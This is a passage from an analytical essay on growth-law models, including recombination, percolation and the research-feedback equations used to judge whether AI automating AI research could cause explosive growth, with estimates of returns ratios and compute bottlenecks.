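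The published paper also mixes two kinds of invention, modifications of a single earlier invention and combinations of two. Growth is nearly exponential at first, because there are few inventions to combine and modifications dominate. Combinations then take over and growth becomes faster than exponential, until ageing, if it is strong enough, makes growth linear. The same rules can therefore produce all three kinds of growth in one history.

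### A forecast from American patents

In the 2014 preprint of the model, Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the last part of the running total of US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They forecast a critical date of 2027, which gave the best fit of the dates they tried. The fitted total grows as (2027 − t)^(−0.87), which makes ε about 1.15, close to the value of 1 for pairs of inventions that never age.

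The exponent was lower in earlier parts of the record. Plotted against the running total of patents, N, the number of new patents per year grew as N during the industrial revolution, as N^0.5 from then until about 1990, and as N² afterwards. If k is 2, the ageing exponent γ must have been 0.5, then 0.75, then zero, which would mean that obsolescence vanished just when computer makers were replacing their products every few years. A change in k could produce the same pattern, because patent totals can be used to estimate only the product k(1 − γ), not k and γ separately.

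It is unclear which years of data the forecast is based on. In the text, the fit starts in 1980 and the estimate is 0.87 ± 0.09, but the graph's caption gives 1950 and ± 0.06. The rate in the last period grows as N² in the text but as N^(3/2) in another caption, which would halve ε. The preprint describes choosing the window as "far from simple", partly because the patent office's policies affected the counts.

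Later patents provide a better test. In 2010 the fitted curve was 17 years from its critical date, and in 2024 it was 3 years away, so the running total should have grown by a factor of (17/3)^0.87, or about 4.5. The United States Patent and Trademark Office numbers its ordinary patents in sequence, so the latest number is a running total of patents granted. It rose from about 7.9 million at the end of 2010 to about 12.2 million at the end of 2024, a factor of 1.55. Extending the 2010 growth rate of 2.8 per cent a year would have predicted a factor of about 1.5.

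The forecast also fails if we count applications instead of grants. Every granted patent began as an application, so there must have been at least 7.9 million applications by 2010. A 4.5-fold rise would have required at least 27 million more in 14 years, or about 2 million a year, but the office has been receiving roughly 600,000 a year.

The published version leaves out the fit and the graph of the three periods, and states that the model "does not intend to reproduce" the patent series. The failed forecast counts against the fitted date and against the idea that patents had entered a phase of unlimited pairwise combination. It counts less against the threshold itself, since an economy with enough ageing would be on the ordinary side of it. Patents are also an imperfect count of inventions, because changes in law and business strategy can alter how many patents a firm files for the same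 idea.

### The adjacent possible

In the model of Solé and colleagues, k is fixed. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) lets any number of existing things combine. The "adjacent possible" is everything that can be made in one step from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, work out the consequences of this rule for the number of things, M, at the next step:

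next M = (1 − μ)M + s₂·(number of pairs) + s₃·(number of triples) + …

Here μ is the extinction rate, the share of things that disappear at each step. Each s is the share of combinations of a given size that succeed. The sum runs up to the single combination that uses all M things. If every s has the same value, the sum is s·(2^M − M − 1).

If every combination succeeds (s = 1) and nothing goes extinct, two things form one pair, so the next total is 3. Three things form three pairs and one triple, so the total becomes 7. The next totals are 127 and about 10^38. If only 1 per cent of combinations succeed, it takes 85 steps to reach this explosion from two things, and most of those steps are on a nearly flat plateau. Making large combinations harder mainly lengthens the plateau. When each additional component cuts the chance of success by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, the explosion comes after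 18, 144 or 1,392 steps respectively.

This model has a threshold in the extinction rate, at

μ_c = s·(2^M − M − 1)/M

With two things at the start and a 1 per cent success rate, the critical extinction rate, μ_c, is 0.5 per cent per step. Everything eventually dies out if the extinction rate is higher than that, and the number of things explodes if it is lower. Almost no extinction rate gives an intermediate outcome. Even when Cortês and colleagues set the rate within 0.02 per cent of μ_c, the explosion came after 686 steps. If the initial stock is ten things instead of two, μ_c is more than 100 per cent, so no extinction rate can prevent the explosion.

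They also study a variant in which things can change on their own as well as combine, much like the mixed model of Solé and colleagues. With single things producing new ones at 1 per cent per step and combinations succeeding once in a million, M grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps. When M reaches about 17, the combinations overtake the single changes and M explodes. There is almost no sign of this in the exponential part of the curve. If technology worked like this, centuries of steady growth would be poor evidence against a coming transition.

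There are good reasons to doubt that recombination creates such a threshold. In the model, explosive growth begins when M·2^(−M) falls below s, where M is the number of products and s is the share of combinations that succeed. An economy with just 1,000 products could therefore still be on the plateau only if fewer than one combination in 10^298 succeeded. This makes the model better suited to a few dozen very broad categories than to actual inventions, and the choice of categories largely determines the predicted date of the explosion. The model also requires someone or something to try twice as many combinations each time a product is added. Cortês and colleagues propose a version limited by the number of inventors but leave it for later work. I think that limit is too important to leave out of a forecast.

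### One equation, several growth laws

Bellina and colleagues derive several growth curves from the TAP equation by treating time as continuous and varying which combinations count. Counting combinations of every size gives the milestone curves, and other choices give the laws below.

| Record | What combines | Growth law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | Pairs of people | dN/dt proportional to N² | Hyperbola with critical date 2084 |
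| World output, 700 to 2018 | People and existing output, K | dK/dt proportional to K·N, and so to K^(3/2) | Divergence as 1/(t* − t)², with critical date 2048 |
| US patents, 1800 to 2020 | Any number of technology codes, C | dP/dC proportional to e^(βC) | Exponential growth in time, no critical date |

The population law assumes that growth depends on the number of possible pairs, because reproduction takes two people. But when a population doubles, the number of possible pairs quadruples while the number of couples only doubles, and people don't have more children just because they have more potential partners. Kremer's argument about shared ideas gives a better justification for the same equation. The fitted law also predicts that a population of 8 billion will grow by almost 130 million in a year, but actual growth averaged about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023.

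For output, the step from K·N to K^(3/2) relies on the observation that population has grown roughly as the square root of output, so combination alone doesn't produce the exponent. The law does better on recent growth, predicting about 3.6 per cent for the year after 2018, compared with an actual rate of about 3 per cent.

The patent case is the most informative of the three. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses, and Bellina and colleagues treat a patent as a combination of codes. The number of patents then grows exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, as they have since about 1900. The model has no singularity because patents don't create new codes in it. Inventors can combine a steadily growing list of technologies in an enormous number of ways without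 causing explosive growth, as long as the resulting inventions don't add to the list too quickly.

Recombination can produce logarithmic, exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on which inventions the modeller allows to combine. A good fit to any one record is therefore weak evidence for the theory, because the modeller could have fitted a different curve by changing that assumption. Independent evidence about how often new inventions become parts of later ones would be more useful.

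### When most combinations are impossible

The models so far assume that a fixed share of combinations succeeds, wherever inventors look. Percolation models instead give technologies positions, so progress can get stuck. For example, each square on a large grid may be feasible with some fixed probability, and an inventor can only move from one feasible square to a neighbouring one. If few squares are feasible, they form small clusters and the inventor soon runs out of new squares to reach. At a critical density, about 59 per cent for moves along rows and columns, a connected region first stretches across the whole grid. This is a continuous phase transition, which the finite-size effect makes more gradual on a small grid.

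Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, use a space of this kind to explain why innovations cluster and why a few matter far more than the rest. Firms search at random near the best technology they already have. In simulations for the 2005 version, *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces*, a wider search radius made deadlock less likely and raised the average rate of innovation up to a plateau. The radius matters because a wider search can connect separate islands of feasible technologies without making any more technologies feasible. In simple percolation, for example, the critical density falls to about 41 per cent if the inventor can also move diagonally.

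In the historical records behind the model, innovations arrive in bunches, their importance is very unevenly distributed, and their rate of arrival has risen nearly exponentially for several centuries. A later extension, *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, replaces feasible and infeasible squares with degrees of difficulty and lets firms move towards areas where others have recently made progress.

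This threshold separates an economy whose search runs into dead ends from one whose search can continue. Crossing it doesn't make growth explosive, because a search that moves one row at a time still advances at a fairly steady pace past the threshold. Clusters and uneven importance are also common in systems far from any critical point, so they can't show that technology is near one.

### A critical number of products

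A threshold can also depend on how many products an economy has at the start. In *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner imagine a list of all possible products, with random recipes that each make one product from two others. The economy starts with some of the products and repeatedly adds everything it can make until nothing new is possible.

Suppose that the list has 100,000 products with five recipes each on average. If the economy starts with 5,000 products, their equation gives a final total of about 8,000, because each round of invention adds fewer products than the last. If it starts with 6,000, or 20 per cent more, the additions shrink for a few rounds and then grow until the economy has nearly everything on the list, more than ten times the total in the first case.

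The order parameter is the final number of products, and the transition is abrupt because this number jumps. The control parameters are the initial number of products and the number of recipes per product. When recipes are scarce enough, the jump disappears and the final number of products rises smoothly with the initial number, much as the line between liquid and vapour ends at a critical point. Hanel and colleagues suggest the industrial revolution as an example but don't fit the model to it. In a related model in *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007), diversity can also collapse from high to low when the number of products removed passes a critical value.

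In this model, explosive growth ends when the list runs out, so there is no finite-time singularity. The model describes a fast move from one level to another, which makes it closer to a growth-mode model than to a hyperbolic one.

### Creative destruction

New products often drive out old ones, a process that the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction. Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2009), in *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution*, add this process to the random recipes. Some pairs of products help to make a third, and others make a third obsolete. At each step, a product exists if more of the available pairs help to make it than make it obsolete. If the numbers are equal, its status doesn't change. Products also occasionally appear or disappear by chance.

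With 100 products and a chance event about once in 100 steps, the model economy alternated between long quiet periods and bursts in which much of it changed. When chance events were a hundred times as frequent, the economy almost never settled, and when they were a hundred times rarer, it stopped changing. Thurner and colleagues compare the bursts to avalanches on a sandpile, where adding one grain can move a few others or a whole slope. Such a system stays near a critical state by itself over a wide range of settings, whereas a magnet has to be heated or cooled to its Curie point.

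They compared the model with percentage changes in British GDP since 1950, US business failures since 1870 and US patents since 1790. In all three, calm and turbulent periods alternated, and very large changes were more common than a bell curve allows. The frequency of a GDP change was roughly proportional to its size raised to the power −2.8, compared with −2.6 in the model. The model matched business failures poorly. A change twice as large was about 3.5 times rarer in the data but seven times rarer in the model. The variance of the model's changes was also at least 38 times that of GDP changes, but the two are hard to compare because a step in the model has no fixed length in years.

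The comparison gives the model modest support, because many processes produce large, clustered changes. It also doesn't test the model against historical growth rates, because the number of products in the model moves up and down between plateaus with no lasting upward trend.

Klimek, Hausmann and Thurner (2011) ran a more direct test in *Empirical confirmation of creative destruction from world trade data* by comparing many countries instead of relying on one world history. They used data on exports in about 800 product categories from 1984 to 2000. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the years in which products appeared and disappeared. In the real data, new exports came in bursts, and other exports from the same country tended to disappear in the following three years. There was much less sign of disappearances making room for new exports.

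Changes in the number of kinds of goods each country exported also suggested a threshold. Countries with few kinds of exports mostly stayed that way, and countries with nearly all kinds had little left to add, while some of those in the middle diversified very quickly. Klimek and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that started from each country's actual diversity and ran until the total number of export appearances and disappearances matched the data. They interpret the pattern as a "creative phase transition", in which poor countries have too few capabilities to combine.

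But fast change in the middle doesn't require a threshold. Any S-shaped curve is steepest halfway up, including that of a country gradually copying its neighbours' products until none are left. Countries with few exports also differed from the others in wealth, institutions and exposure to war, any of which could have held them back. Nearly all the products in the data were new only to the country that began exporting them, and countries at the frontier already exported products in almost all 800 categories when the data began. The trade records are therefore evidence about how countries catch up with existing technology.

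## When does research that speeds up research become explosive?

The recombination models mostly leave out the researchers who have to try the combinations. Economists who study research start with those researchers and how much harder their work gets as the easy ideas run out. In Kremer's model, progress fed more people, which meant more researchers and further progress, and growth stopped accelerating when families got smaller. AI systems that do research could restart this feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips run more of them.

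### The research law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed the equation behind most recent models of this loop:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies progress by only about 1.6, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

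With β above zero, a fixed staff can't even keep up exponential growth. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, which falls as A rises unless L rises too. The growth rate is steady only when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, and then

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, r. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year.

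Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord, like several earlier modellers, takes A to be the efficiency of AI software, so a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research, then L = CA, and the law becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth law with ε = λ − β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvement 2^β times harder. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

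The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but in most estimates, as here, it means λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because both quantities are above 1 in the same cases, and they are equal when β is 1.

| λ | β | Returns ratio, λ/β | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | Each doubling time, as a multiple of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
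| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.93 |

The last row has the highest returns ratio but the slowest of the three explosions. The returns ratio determines whether growth is explosive, while the speed depends on ε, which equals β(r − 1).

Because A measures efficiency, the law describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each AI researcher no more intelligent than before. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that looked more useful.

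The law also assumes that a fixed share of the AI labour stays in research. Li and colleagues show that a smaller fixed share only delays the explosion, but a share that keeps shrinking can prevent it. If the share falls as A^(−γ), growth is no longer explosive once γ reaches 1 − 1/r. With r at 1.39, that means moving about 47 per cent of the labour to other work by the time A has grown tenfold, and 85 per cent by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

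### Where estimates of the returns ratio come from

Nobody has yet observed a research loop without people in it, so estimates of r come from human research. The simplest method uses the steady-growth formula. If the number of researchers in a field doubled three times while the efficiency of its software doubled four times, r is about 4/3. Companies rarely publish the number of people working on AI software, so modellers often use substitutes such as counts of published papers, which miss useful work done in neighbouring fields.

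The most prominent recent figures are in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a September working paper by Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Li and colleagues cite its central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. The journalist Dong Jing (2026) reports in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* that the paper uses historical data from three subfields of AI, with central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI took over all the research and these returns persisted, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

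The growth law gives nearly the same answer. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it reaches ten times its initial value when nine tenths of that time has passed. With ε at 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve diverges after 19 months, and the growth rate is ten times as high after 17 months. A year of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

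The estimate of 1.40 for λ is strange, however, because it means that doubling the research staff multiplies progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep the figure below 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 for this reason. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research effort.

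A study can find a λ above 1 because it leaves out an input that grew along with labour. Suppose progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.5 and on computing power for experiments with an exponent of 0.45. If computing power grew twice as fast as labour, a study that counted only labour would find λ = 0.5 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.4. But in an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips stays roughly fixed, so the relevant value is 0.5. With β at 1.01, r is then about 0.5 and growth is not explosive.

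A λ of 1.40 could also be legitimate if better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, because the effective workforce then grows faster than A. If the workforce is proportional to A² and the true λ is 0.7, the feedback strength is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, even though duplication is as bad as economists expect.

Steady growth in the data would also make it hard to separate λ from β, because only their ratio affects the growth rates. A modeller can therefore be right about whether the threshold is crossed but badly wrong about the date of the singularity. For example, with λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505, r is still 1.39, but ε is halved, so the singularity is twice as far away for the same initial growth rate.

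In the one estimate that counts computing power as a research input, doing so lowers r considerably. The forum's automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives growth rates of 1.3 for research computing, 0.85 for researchers and 1.1 for software efficiency, all in the same units. If researchers were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, the combined input grew at about 1.15, so r is about 0.96 when both grow together. If only labour grows, r falls to about 0.3 because labour is only a third of the input.

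This calculation gives computing and labour fixed weights, and few people would be confident that computing's weight is exactly two thirds. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace such assumptions. One would assign computing budgets to research teams at random. If teams with half the computing power progressed almost as fast as the others, computing's weight could hardly be as high as two thirds.

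The published central estimates put AI research somewhat above the threshold, but a fairly ordinary correction puts it well below. Chan and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* (Diario TI, 2026).

Li and colleagues treat ε as unknown and allow it to be arbitrarily close to the threshold at zero. Even if ε is known to be positive, so that the model certainly explodes, the average waiting time is infinite, because tiny values of ε produce enormous delays. A forecaster can still give a median date.

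### Faster than exponential without diverging

As Ord's N·log N example showed, growth can outrun every exponential and still never diverge. His general test for a singularity lets the rate of progress be any positive function of the level already reached:

dA/dt = f(A)

To climb a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

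t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The curve diverges at t* if this integral is finite; otherwise it eventually reaches every height but is never infinite at any finite time. When f(A) is A^1.1, the time per step shrinks fast enough to make the integral finite. When f(A) is A·log A, the time to reach a height A grows as log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit. Slightly stronger feedback, with f(A) = A·(log A)², makes the integral finite again, so the curve diverges.

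A research community could plausibly follow the A·log A law. If A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits a little from the others' work, individual productivity might rise with the logarithm of A. Multiplying that by the number of researchers gives A·log A. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. But duplicated work or increasingly difficult ideas would easily push growth out of such a narrow zone, so this case is mostly a curiosity in the continuous model.

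A rising growth rate does not by itself show that growth is hyperbolic, though many people would call it that if some measure of AI, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in a year and three trillion-fold in two years, but it would never reach a singularity. Returns measured over a limited range also cannot show whether the integral is finite, since that depends on f(A) at levels nobody has reached.

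Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured by strength itself. Taking a logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of something that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

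Other changes of measure can remove an infinity. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. This time becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero, but that only means the system gets everything right on one kind of task. He thinks METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but the system could still be poor at learning from experience or having new ideas.

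### The time one round takes

The equations so far let every improvement speed up research at once. Real research comes in rounds, since someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. If A_n is the level of technology after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

However steep the function f is, A remains finite after any finite number of rounds. For example, f(A) = A² produces hyperbolic growth in continuous time, but only double-exponential growth in the number of rounds.

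A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, T_n, and proves that A diverges at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- A_n grows without limit as the rounds go on.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation time shrinks as 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no singularity. If instead the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01 and each round adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 101 units and A still grows without limit, so A diverges within that time.

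The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years thanks to human engineers. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the AI engineers as well, and so halve the time to the next doubling. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on:

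2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

But engineers have to build each generation of chips before they can use it. The table repeats the example with a minimum generation time of one month, and then of six months.

| Time since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times the initial speed | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
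| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,000 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | 1.07 billion | 256 |

All three histories are identical for the first three and a half years. After that, any minimum turns the hyperbola into an exponential whose doubling time equals the minimum. Speeds still grow about four thousandfold a year with a one-month minimum, which is hardly reassuring, but only fourfold with a six-month minimum.

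Generation times in AI vary widely. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technique could take decades, and improving the main training stage of a model takes months. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the time for a whole round arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it quite plausible that the time levels off at some minimum while each round still improves A by a fixed percentage. In that case, an explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as machines shorten the rounds, settle into faster exponential growth, and finally plateau.

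The returns ratio, r, still matters when each round of improvement takes time. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, D, between an improvement in software and its use in research. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, but if r is above 1, log A eventually multiplies by r in every period of length D. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, log A eventually grows about 3.7-fold a year, and A itself grows as a double exponential. The threshold between slowing and accelerating growth therefore remains even when a delay rules out a singularity.

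### Work that only people can do

Ord's minimum generation time is one kind of bottleneck. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described another in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can limit growth. Suppose that people must still do a tenth of the work in every research project, and that neither they nor the AI can go ahead without the other. Even if the AI does the remaining nine tenths instantly, research goes only ten times as fast.

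If the human share of research is fixed, there is no explosion, because the pace of research has a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion requires the human share to keep shrinking. If the AI's part takes no time, the pace of research is proportional to one divided by the human share. Under the research law, each doubling of software efficiency, A, makes research harder by a factor of 2^β, so the human share has to fall by more than that factor with each doubling. With β at about 1, the share has to more than halve each time.

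The share does seem to be falling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's coding agents, working alone, rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. But success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If every project needs both, the lower success rate matters more.

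The reply to Aghion and colleagues is that a task stops being a bottleneck once somebody automates it, and software that gets better at research may also get better at the tasks that are hard to automate. This argument is reasonable for tasks like writing code, but harder to judge for choosing research questions, partly because researchers often find out only much later whether they chose well.

### A shortage of chips

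Even a fully automated laboratory needs computing power for its experiments. Whitfill and Wu replace L in the research law with a combination of labour and research computing, K, that lets the modeller choose how well one can stand in for the other. With equal weights the formula is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The crucial number is ρ. When it is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When it is negative, the two are complements, and with K fixed, research effort has a ceiling however much labour is added. A forum post with almost the same title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with ρ = −0.2. Starting from K = L = 1, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort sixfold, and a million times as much raises it 24-fold, against a ceiling of 32.

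As research effort approaches the ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, and the exponent in the research law falls from 1 + λ − β towards 1 − β. Growth could then be explosive only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. But in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused an explosion, and there is no sign of that in any industry.

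The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. It is only 2 when ρ is −1, and it rises without limit as ρ approaches zero. ρ is hard to estimate from past data because AI companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so there is little record of what happens when one grows a thousandfold and the other doesn't.

The main reply, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, labour and effective computing power grow together. The formula's output then doubles each time A doubles, whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears.

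Much of the disagreement about compute therefore comes down to the size of a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, which get cheaper to train every year, Forethought's reply works. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, every experiment uses a sizeable share of the company's chips however efficient the software becomes, and the number of experiments hardly grows.

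Companies could also use the money that better AI earns to buy more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what abundant machine intelligence might do for production and for technology outside AI. When there are several loops, the strength of each is the product of the strengths of its links, and growth accelerates when the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Suppose β is 1, so the existing level of technology neither helps nor hinders the next improvement, and the loop through AI researchers has a strength of 0.7. Adding a second loop with a strength of 0.4, from better AI to higher revenue to more chips, would bring the total to 1.1, so growth would accelerate even though neither loop would be explosive alone. But the loop through revenue includes building factories and power stations, so its generation time is likely to be years.

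### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether the combined feedback has passed the threshold. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the human staff, the chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. They avoid the label "recursive self-improvement", which people have used for everything from AI that helps its programmers a little to AI that designs its successor alone.

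The model measures AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its threshold is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index. The estimated rise since coding agents came into use is about 9 per cent per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers at AI companies. At that rate, research productivity doubles after about eight points, compared with five at the threshold. The feedback is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as the threshold requires.

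That estimate is closer to the threshold than some sceptics' estimates. Naam calculates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The gap between the two estimates suggests that the data do little to settle the question.

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is rough. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. Engineers' reports of how much faster they work are weak evidence of how much faster a whole company makes discoveries, particularly if it has to wait for chips or data. An average since coding agents arrived can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been increasing. In the note, the two researchers review possible bottlenecks in people, experiments, data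 and training. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI (*Mother Jones*, 2026, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

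A doubled pace is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. An assistant that made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved would double the pace of progress without causing any further acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each further gain in capability raises research productivity when the supply of chips is fixed. Anthropic's supply was growing throughout. The analysis of bottlenecks would have helped estimate this effect, but Anthropic redacted it from the published report, saying that the most important evidence could help its competitors.

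Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that AI companies could release without revealing their methods. They include the growth rate of software efficiency inside each company, how each company divides its research spending among people, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. With the first two, other researchers could repeat Ho and Whitfill's calculation of r for individual companies and check how much the result depends on the weight given to chips.

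## Has progress come in distinct phases with fast changes of rate?

In Kremer's hyperbolic model, the industrial revolution continues a curve that had been steepening since the Stone Age. Growth-mode models instead divide the past into separate ages of hunting, farming and industry, as many historians do.

### Two million years in three modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such a model to estimates of world output. His May 2000 revision, the source of the figures below, covers two million years with 54 data points. For most of that time, only population numbers are available. The economic historian Brad De Long had converted them into output by estimating income per person, which hardly changed until recently, so the series mostly tracks population before about 1800.

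Hanson first tried adding up several exponentials:

world output = a₁·2^(t/T₁) + a₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is a mode with its own doubling time, T, and a constant, a, for its size. A fast mode that starts very small makes no visible difference for a long time. Then it overtakes the slower one, and total output soon grows at the new rate. With four terms, the average error was 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Three terms fitted visibly worse, but the extra term, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. It dominated from 1730 to 1903 and seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of modes allows.

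Hanson preferred a second model, which has three modes and an adjustable speed for each switch.

| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the preferred model | Start of dominance in the preferred model | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – |
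| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

In the preferred model, the farming mode grows about 250 times as fast as hunting, and the industrial mode about 140 times as fast as farming. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode and about 190-fold during farming. Hanson's forecast of another, much faster mode within a century relies on the rough similarity between the two speedups and between the two output multiples. Both of his models have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three at most, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra ones.

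The evidence for the hunting mode is very thin, because only two of the estimates are for dates before 10,000 BC. One, from genetic evidence, is about 10,000 people in two million BC. The other is about half a million people, which Hanson dates to 750,000 BC. These two and the first of the later estimates lie close to an exponential curve, but they can't show that growth was steady throughout a period that makes up more than 99 per cent of the record. The population could have crashed and recovered many times between them.

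### Why farming arrived sharply and industry gradually

To control the speed of a switch, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Whitfill and Wu use the same kind of formula for chips and labour. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, then

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, combined output is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, it is the larger of the two, so the economy switches instantly when the new mode overtakes the old. As a falls towards zero, the switch gets slower.

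The reason is easier to see from the growth rate, which is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. The weight on the new mode is

s = y^a/(x^a + y^a)

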